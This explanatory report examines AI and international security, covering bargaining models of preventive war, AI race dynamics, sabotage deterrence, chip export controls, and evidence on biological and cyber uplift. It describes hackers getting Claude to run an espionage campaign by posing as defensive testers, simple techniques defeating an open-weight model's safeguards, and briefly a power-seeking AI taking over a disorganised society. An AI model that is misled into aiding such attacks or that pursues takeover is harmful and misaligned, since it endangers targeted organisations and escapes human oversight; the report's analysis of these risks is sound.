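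In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research institute, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced AI equal to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of human ones. His five problems are a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in the balance of power, help for non-experts who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent powers, and instability caused by the race to develop advanced AI. A wonder weapon might, for instance, find and exploit so many flaws in an enemy's networks that a single cyberattack would be decisive.

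Such an advantage could come from AI that does AI research. Suppose one developer automates its research six months before its rival and then works ten times as fast. In those six months it makes as much progress as it used to make in five years. When the rival automates too, it needs only six months to reach the same point, so it is still six months behind. But the gap in capability is now ten times as large, and a government that fell behind might not believe it would get those six months to catch up.

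The size of the gap depends on what automation cannot speed up. If AI makes 80% of the research ten times faster but the other 20% consists of waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, the whole process becomes only 3.6 times as fast:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6.

The six-month lead is then worth about 21 months of progress at the old pace instead of five years. METR estimates an even smaller speedup, with Anthropic now improving its models about twice as fast as before, but people still direct that research. More than 20 researchers argued in September 2026 that this could change soon, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). In some of their extrapolations, which they call tentative, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

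A country must also turn a lead in research into a lead in weapons, which takes time. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody would still have to build the factories and retrain the units, and people in the armed forces who disagree about how to do this would have to settle thousands of small questions. He suspects the country that gains most militarily will be the one that uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, which depends at least as much on its politics and institutions as on its AI.

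The military analyst Paul Scharre, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, similarly calls the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition". He notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. That small share is good evidence that armies have not yet reorganised around AI, but weaker evidence of how they would behave after a rival used AI to win a battle. Cyberattacks are also an exception to the argument about factories, because software can go from research to use in days.

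Fearon's main objection is that even an enormous lead would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, as long as some of the rival's weapons survived. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. AI could make a country far richer without changing how much risk its rival will accept.

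In the worked example, if each side loses 0.4 by fighting instead of 0.1, war today is worth only 0.1 to B, and A can credibly leave B up to 0.6 later, so B has no reason to attack. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage preventive war as well as conquest, unless B expects the new technology to take away its ability to retaliate.

Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a country that has them. He mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground. Of Mitre's five problems, he thinks the wonder weapon and the shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack on a rival's AI projects. This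 is a strong case against panic over conquest, but it addresses less of what governments fear, since a state can lose markets, allies and influence without losing territory. Fearon also admits that a system able to manipulate a country's leaders at will would undermine his argument.

### Fear of an advantage that may not exist

A government might attack because it believes a rival will gain a decisive advantage, even if such an advantage is impossible. Patell and Guest doubt that one is possible, but think adversaries of the United States might consider preventive war if they expected America to gain one and use it to threaten their survival. These adversaries may not be reassured that American companies, rather than the government, are building the most capable systems. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently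 connected the company's abilities with American state power.

The likelihood of a preventive attack is disputed. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to the period before one state builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and concludes that the risk is significant. Patell and Guest report that expert estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely, and that those of a group at RAND are at the low end.

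Uncertainty makes an attack less attractive, as a change to the example shows. Suppose B thinks A's weapons will work with probability q, and that otherwise its own chance of winning will stay at 0.5. If the weapons fail, A could get only 0.4 by fighting, so B could keep up to 0.6. With d at 0.95, peace is worth at most

0.05 + 0.95 × [0.3q + 0.6(1 − q)] = 0.62 − 0.285q,

and B attacks only if q is above about 77%. But these are the best terms B could hope for. If A always drives the hardest bargain it can, B will later get only what it could win by fighting, which is 0.1 if the weapons work and 0.4 if they don't. In that case B attacks if q is above roughly 11%. A government that expects its rival to be ruthless therefore needs much less evidence before it acts.

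Patell and Guest want the United States to use this sensitivity by showing restraint, so that adversaries believe it would not destroy them even if it could. They describe two obstacles. A penalty large enough to keep a country to its promise today may look trivial once AI has made that country much richer and stronger. Intentions also change. A president may sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or discover new ambitions once domination becomes possible.

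Public promises are weak protection for the same reasons, and American voters might not punish a leader who broke one to the country's advantage. Patell and Guest place more hope in steps that would make domination technically difficult, and in combining several measures. One measure they consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They concede that commitment would be very hard if the United States were certain to gain overwhelming power. But the figures above suggest that a small change in a rival's expectations could be enough when the rival is unsure.

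The rising state can also limit its own strength. Fearon's example is older European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, so they would have less reason to attack it. An equivalent for AI might be to share chips or models with a rival, but this would strengthen a possible enemy.

### How racing reduces care

Fear of a rival's success also gives each side a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how this affects safety when several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care equals the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone.

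Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. Each team values a safe win at 1, a safe win by the other team at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between them. If the leader's level of care is s, which is also the probability that its win would be safe, the follower can overtake it only with a level of care below s − Δ. The follower gains from doing so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), that is, if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its level of care at Δ/e, or takes full care if Δ/e is 1 or more.

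| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

With the same lead, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20% if the teams regard a rival's victory as only a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, rather than equally bad. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams can also increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can information. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win, while one that can't see how far ahead its rival is may give up safety for nothing.

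Sarah Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous situation is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because governments may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. A faster, more transparent race could therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger, since companies are already cutting corners on safety and security to keep up.

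Kreps's argument about information and the model's result may both be right, because they concern different disasters. The model covers only accidents caused by haste, not attacks by a government that overestimates its rival. The size of the lead also has mixed effects. In the table, doubling the leader's advantage makes the leader more careful, but in the bargaining example a larger shift in power gives the other side more reason to attack.

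The model also makes the strong assumptions that there is one winner, one decisive moment and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. In practice, a company would have a reason to be careful if unreliable AI systems drove customers away, and so would an army if its weapons might hit its own troops. If safety research makes systems more useful, the trade-off partly disappears. The percentages in the table are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The effect of enmity depends less on these assumptions, because it requires only that a team will accept some risk to avoid an outcome it hates.

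### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that finds the prospect of a rival's success intolerable could threaten to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of this kind, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks on model training and, if those fail, by physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already roughly in this position, and want to make it more stable by clarifying how each side would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

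The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it never has to act if deterrence works, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of what the rival is doing. The proposal is therefore a plan to manage and limit preventive attacks, and it depends on whether states can detect a bid for AI dominance, agree on what counts as one and stop the sabotage from escalating into war.

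Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what program it is running. Brundage thinks outside observation alone is unlikely to reveal whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. He is more hopeful about monitoring that the other side accepts. Advanced chips come from few suppliers and can do a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors could add up a country's known uses of its chips and work out how much computing power is unexplained, or "dark compute". But this requires the suspected state to cooperate, and it would reveal little about a better algorithm, which might turn a permitted amount of computing power into a decisive lead. In the earlier example, rivals would have only six months to notice that a developer had automated its research.

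Even with good information, states would have to agree on a red line. A ban on "bids for dominance" would be too vague, because the same model can design both drugs and missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so intertwined that verifying a state's compliance with limits on AI would expose its economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware.

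Without a clear line, a state may act on weak suspicions. Suppose state B would lose 0.3 of the prize if a rival's bid succeeded, and 0.05 if it sabotaged the rival, including the risk of retaliation. If the sabotage were certain to work, B would expect to gain from it whenever it thought the chance of a real bid was above one in six. At that threshold, five out of six projects it attacked would have been harmless. B's threat is believable because it would lose little by carrying out the sabotage, but this also makes it more likely to attack a harmless project by mistake.

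Brundage accepts that states may need to threaten force in extreme cases. He wants any such threat to follow from a confirmed violation of published safety and security standards, after a series of milder penalties. Governments would then know what to avoid, which they can't know if a rival attacks whenever it feels threatened.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, divides the ways of preventing an attack on AI projects into protecting the projects, threatening to retaliate and offering the attacker a reason to hold back. Retaliation works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. A state could blame the wrong rival or mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack. The attacker would be easier to identify after an airstrike on a data centre, but the victim would probably feel it had to respond. A state that expects sabotage also has good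 reason to hide its projects and build them underground, which makes them harder for everyone to detect.

Fearon's argument also weakens the case for sabotage. If no state can use AI to escape nuclear retaliation, sabotage would prevent much less harm, and a risky attack is harder to justify. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja offer a reply in a later article, arguing that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that states could build that trust deliberately.

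*Superintelligence Strategy* warns convincingly that a state which openly seeks dominance will invite attacks on its data centres. Its plan for stability is less convincing, because most of the conditions for stable deterrence would require inspections and agreed limits, which rivals have so far not trusted each other enough to accept.

### Export controls

Governments already use a milder means of slowing a rival. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has changed the rules several times since. The near-monopolies described earlier make such controls possible. Akimitsu notes that a state with authority over a central point in a supply chain can cut others off, and sometimes watch what passes through it.

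Whether export controls make a preventive war more or less likely depends partly on who imposes them. A declining state that uses them to slow a rising one has less reason to attack, because it will lose less by waiting. But if the leading state uses them to extend its lead, the other side will lose more by waiting and so has more reason to attack. Suppose that B can buy chips freely and expects its chance of winning to fall only from 0.5 to 0.35. A can then get 0.55 by fighting later, which leaves B as much as 0.45. B would get only 0.4 by attacking now, so it has no reason to attack, however much it cares about the future. If controls reduce B's later chance to 0.2, the situation is the same as in the original example, and a patient B attacks.

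Trade restrictions can also affect the risk of war without changing the balance of power. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) analyses a trade barrier that makes both a declining and a rising state poorer but leaves the shift in power between them unchanged. With less to divide, the declining state may have a weaker motive to fight. Chip controls differ because they are meant to change the shift in power.

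A war in Taiwan is an additional danger. AI chips everywhere depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, so a war could halt AI development in many countries at once. As long as China can buy chips made in Taiwan, it has a commercial reason to keep the factories running. Cutting off its supply weakens that reason, though a war would still do enormous damage to the rest of China's trade.

Brundage would make access to chips conditional on good behaviour. A country that accepted audits and met agreed safety standards could buy the next generation of chips, and one that broke the rules would lose supplies or have its chips switched off remotely. Unlike a permanent ban, this gives a rival something to gain from peace. But the rival would have to trust the supplier to keep selling once the supplier was far ahead, and a remote switch would give the supplier another way to break its promise.

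## Malicious misuse: more people able to cause mass harm

Small groups have rarely been able to kill on the scale of a war, even when they wanted to, and AI could change that by supplying skills they lack. Deterrence and export controls work on governments because governments have territory to defend and trade to lose, but these measures do little against a sect that nobody has noticed.

Malicious misuse requires someone who intends the harm, so it does not include the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It covers propaganda as well as violence, but most concern about mass harm in the near future is about biological and cyber attacks. Martin compared eight weapons technologies and singled out these two for the near term, because they depend heavily on software, can do great damage and are becoming easier to obtain.

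AI helps different attackers in different ways. An individual with a grievance usually has no training, money or helpers, so patient, expert advice from an AI could help a great deal. Criminal groups mostly want money and would gain nothing from an epidemic, but they will disable a hospital's computers for a ransom. States already employ virologists and professional hackers, so AI mainly lets them run more operations with the same staff.

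### The expected number of attacks

A simple model multiplies three quantities:

expected attacks per year = N × a × s.

N is the number of people who want to carry out a mass attack, a is the share of them who are able to, and s is the chance that an able person tries and succeeds within a year.

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out such an attack and 0.1% of them, one person, could do it. If s is 5%, the expected number of attacks is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If AI raises the able share to 1%, ten people could do it, and the expected number is 0.5 a year. When attacks happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The increase from 0.05 to 0.5 attacks a year therefore raises the chance of at least one attack in ten years from about 39% to more than 99%.

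| Case | Share able (a) | Chance of trying and succeeding (s) | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1% | 5% | 0.05 | 39% |
| AI raises the able share tenfold | 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 99% |
| Better defence then halves s | 1% | 2.5% | 0.25 | 92% |
| Better defence then cuts s tenfold | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 39% |

These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how many people want to commit mass murder, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The model is still useful because it shows that defenders must offset the whole rise in the share of people able to attack to return to the old level of risk, and that halving the attackers' success rate hardly changes the ten-year figure.

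The formula also counts each attacker at most once a year. That suits biological attacks better than hacking, where one capable person can attack hundreds of organisations. The formula also leaves out the size of attacks, although AI might make each one worse without making attacks more common.

### Why mass attacks have been rare

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and fewer still would keep wanting to through months of tedious laboratory work. Those who do want to seldom have the skills. Someone who has trained for years as a microbiologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. Would-be attackers are therefore probably much less likely than the general population to have the necessary skills. An AI tutor could weaken this protection even if it taught only what experts already know, because its students would not have to spend years among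 those experts.

Knowledge from books is also not enough for laboratory work. Much of the skill is tacit, learned by practice and hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a culture is unhealthy. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a clear wish to kill, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have. These failures are good evidence that intent and money are not enough, but weaker evidence that a group would fail if it could ask an expert at every step why its last attempt had not worked.

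Attackers also need materials and a laboratory, which a language model cannot provide, and this limits how much good advice can achieve. Suppose an attack requires success at five stages and a novice has a 50% chance at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An AI that makes one stage certain only doubles this, to about 6%, while an AI that raises the chance at every stage to 70% increases it to about 17%. A model that is moderately useful at every stage may therefore add more danger than one that answers every planning question perfectly but cannot help with laboratory work.

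Defence mostly works by lowering the chance that someone able to cause mass harm succeeds. The police may find the plotters, a supplier may refuse an order, and doctors may contain an outbreak early. An AI developer may also notice plotters using its model, unless the model is open-weight and runs on the plotters' own computers.

### Measuring uplift in biology

Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A would-be attacker without AI still has search engines, textbooks and videos, so a model's correct answer to a dangerous question may provide no uplift if the same answer is on the first page of search results.

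Uplift can also look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. Raising 1,000 novices' chance of being able to attack from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold increase and adds nine capable people. Raising 20 trained people's chance from 20% to 40% only doubles it, but adds four. A test that includes only novices would miss the increase among trained people.

The best evidence on novices comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that detect dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on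 five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three tasks at the core of this work. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

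On other measures, the group with AI did somewhat better. It succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Those with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

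They combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62) and completion of the core sequence 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). If AI multiplied the able share in the earlier example by 1.32, the chance of an attack within ten years would rise from 39% to 48%, or to between 29% and 69% using the ends of the range. The trial makes a tenfold increase from mid-2025 models look unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller increase that would matter.

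The trial was too small to reliably detect moderate effects on the main measure. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, but almost everyone failed. With so few successes, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into a whole project. A real attacker would face more obstacles, and AI might help with some of them or with none. The trial therefore measured only part of what an attack would require. Other conditions were strict. For example, participants could not study outside their sessions or ask another person for advice.

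One reason for failure was that models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong reagents, and novices could not tell. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

### From 2025 models to 2026 models

The trial is weaker evidence about newer models because several of these obstacles could shrink. Hong and colleagues note that models built for biology have since become much less prone to errors in sequences and protocols. Novices may also get better at questioning AI, and somebody could build tools that guide them through a procedure on screen. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

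General models have improved as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that the best ones exceed its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. AISI also reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that these models are increasingly able to help people in real time with laboratory work.

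But high scores on written questions are weak evidence of uplift. Models already did very well on biology tests in mid-2025, and the trial's novices still mostly failed. Only repeating the trial with newer models would show convincingly whether they help novices more, and nobody seems to have published such a result for 2026 models. The null result is a reason to doubt that the tested models help novices, but extending it to current models assumes that nothing important has changed.

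Developers cannot wait for an eight-week trial of every new model, so they set thresholds in advance. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the developer promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, and it turned out to give novices little measurable help with the work tested. The trial could easily have missed a real effect, though, so its result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake.

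Anthropic's later *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In the model above, help for well-resourced groups mainly raises s, because many of their members already had the ability. Both findings are the developer's judgments of its own product. A company has commercial reasons to understate a danger, but its reputation would suffer if a model it called safe helped to cause a disaster.

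Safeguards also vary between developers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

### Cyberattacks

In biology, AI mostly gives advice and a person has to do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can cause severe harm even through systems with little autonomy. But AI can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so the need for tacit manual skill and scarce materials protects victims far less.

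Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest early case of such misuse, in which hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers deceived Claude by presenting their work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

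If people do only 10 to 20% of a hacking unit's work, and their time limits how many operations it can run, the unit could run five to ten times as many. That would increase the number of attacks even if the number of capable attackers stayed the same. The 10 to 20% estimate deserves some caution because it comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and outside researchers complained that the company had published few technical details they could check.

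AISI's tests provide better-controlled evidence. Its researchers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

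AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger protections and, unlike The Last Ones, no route that the designers planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

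In AISI's hardened cyber range, the models received a goal but no method. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in earlier ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026), which a criminal group could easily afford.

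The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team was watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and an important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Zero Energy is also small and has no cloud services, which most organisations now use. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide might have improved them.

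The results are strong evidence that a model can find an unplanned route through a carefully secured network, but they are a poor guide to how it would do against alert defenders. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did not think the test proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

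OpenAI had already reached a similar view of Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capabilities. A model at the "High" level removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A "Critical" model could, for instance, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. AISI's result gives this designation some independent support, since Zero Energy was a hardened target and the models had only a goal. But the designation covers what a model can do when nobody restrains it, and is little guide to how many people will be able to use that ability.

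The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks show that the use of AI by attackers is spreading, but the newspaper does not estimate how much AI contributed, so the attacks might have succeeded without it.

### Defenders' head start and the open-weight gap

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Restricting access has drawbacks, but here it clearly gave defenders a head start.

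The head start lasted less than five months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find and exploit security flaws. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques still defeated those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it.

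How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks depends on what one measures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks that test one skill, and almost seven months behind on simulated network attacks. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated about four months.

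Open-weight models seem to catch up on single skills before they can carry out long attacks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on a software flaw in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

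Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, fits the same pattern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most successful closed models did so in six and seven. An attacker can try again after a failure, and if the runs were independent, 22 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. In a real network, however, each failure might alert somebody, and the simulation does not penalise this.

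When frontier models improve quickly, models released a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol came out a few months before GPT-6 Astra, yet it never solved the range that Astra solved every time. Fast progress also means that abilities restricted today will soon be widely available. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra in hacking to appear during 2027.

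Whether a four-month head start is enough depends on how fast organisations install fixes. Suppose 10,000 systems share a flaw, defenders publish a fix the day they find it, and the owners of half the remaining unpatched systems install it every two months. After eight months 625 systems are still exposed, and after four months 2,500 are, so halving the head start quadruples the number of targets. If owners installed fixes within hours, as the National Cyber Security Centre now advises, the open-weight gap would matter much less for flaws that defenders had already found.

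Large software companies can come close to that speed. A small hospital may have only one technician and an old machine that nobody can repair without switching it off. The Centre advises organisations to replace such systems or take them offline. AI could eventually favour defenders if it finds most flaws before developers release their software. For the next year or two, though, the old software still in use seems more likely to favour attackers.

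Defence against disease cannot move this fast. Even if AI designed a vaccine in days, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. A head start of a few months would therefore give less protection against disease than against hacking, and measures taken before an attack, such as checks by laboratory suppliers, matter more.

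## How the channels feed one another and where remedies conflict

Some harms spread from one channel to another on their own, and a response to harm in one channel can also cause harm in another. Many defences against misuse give somebody power over other people. A government may read everyone's messages to find plotters, and a developer that wants to keep hackers away from its model has to decide who else may use it. Some defences carry less of this risk. For example, a laboratory supplier that checks its customers hinders would-be attackers without gaining much power over anyone else.

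### How one harm leads to another

Market power becomes political power when money can buy something politicians need, such as advertising or jobs in their districts. AI investment added an estimated $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Amodei has warned that fortunes in the trillions would give a few people outsize political influence, and he and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But companies often want different things from a government and spend money opposing one another. Anthropic's wealth also did not stop the Department of War from excluding it. AI companies' influence is probably most dangerous when they agree, because then nobody with comparable resources opposes them.

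Rivalry between states gives governments a reason to tolerate a few very large AI companies at home. A government may worry that breaking up its leading company, or making it share its technology, would let a foreign competitor overtake it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. But rivalry justifies concentration only if officials believe that large companies advance faster than competing smaller ones. If they shared Goldstein and Salib's view that competition drives progress, rivalry would be a reason to keep more companies in the market.

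Fear of misuse can justify surveillance if plots leave traces a computer could find. Suppose ten people in a country of 48 million are planning an attack, and an AI that reads everyone's messages flags 90% of plotters and 0.1% of everybody else. It will flag nine plotters and about 48,000 innocent people. The police then have a reason to keep files on all of them, and a later ruler can change what the system looks for. This danger is much smaller where courts can order the police to delete the files and the law ends the programme once the emergency is over.

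A weakened state is also easier to attack. If AI replaces many workers, a government may lose tax revenue and cut the staff who repair public computer systems, so criminals need less skill to disable a hospital. A hostile state may attack at the same time, expecting a divided government to respond slowly. But the weakness has to affect the services that stop attacks, and a country whose parliament cannot agree on a budget may still have excellent virologists.

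### The polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) combines links like these into a single route to existential catastrophe. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that together these will do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He also claims that the total damage will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe.

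Bales supports the second claim mainly by arguing that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality may lead to unrest, in which people who feel shut out of the elite try to overthrow it. Emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in Britain, where hospitals had little spare capacity at the peaks. Rich people with private hospitals and guarded homes notice less of the damage, although they hold much of the power to repair it. Disinformation makes it harder for voters to agree on what has gone wrong.

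Harms can also reinforce one another in a loop. Disinformation might damage the economy, and people who lose their jobs might then become more receptive to disinformation. Suppose the first round does harm H, and each further round does a fraction r of the harm of the round before. If r is below 1, the total is

H(1 + r + r² + …) = H / (1 − r).

The total is 1.25 times the original harm if r is 0.2, and five times if r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. Bales does not give this formula, and nobody knows the value of r for a real society. But under the formula, a modest improvement in a society's ability to recover could substantially reduce the total harm. For example, reducing r from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the total from five times the original harm to about 3.3 times.

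Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. First, power could become extremely concentrated, and disordered institutions might be unable to stop it. Second, competition could push people to hand over so many decisions that AI systems run society without anyone steering it, much as in gradual disempowerment. Third, a power-seeking AI could take over a society too disorganised to resist. Concentrated power would make a takeover easier for an AI or a human plotter, because either might need to seize only one centre of control. Bales mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered parts of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was spread out.

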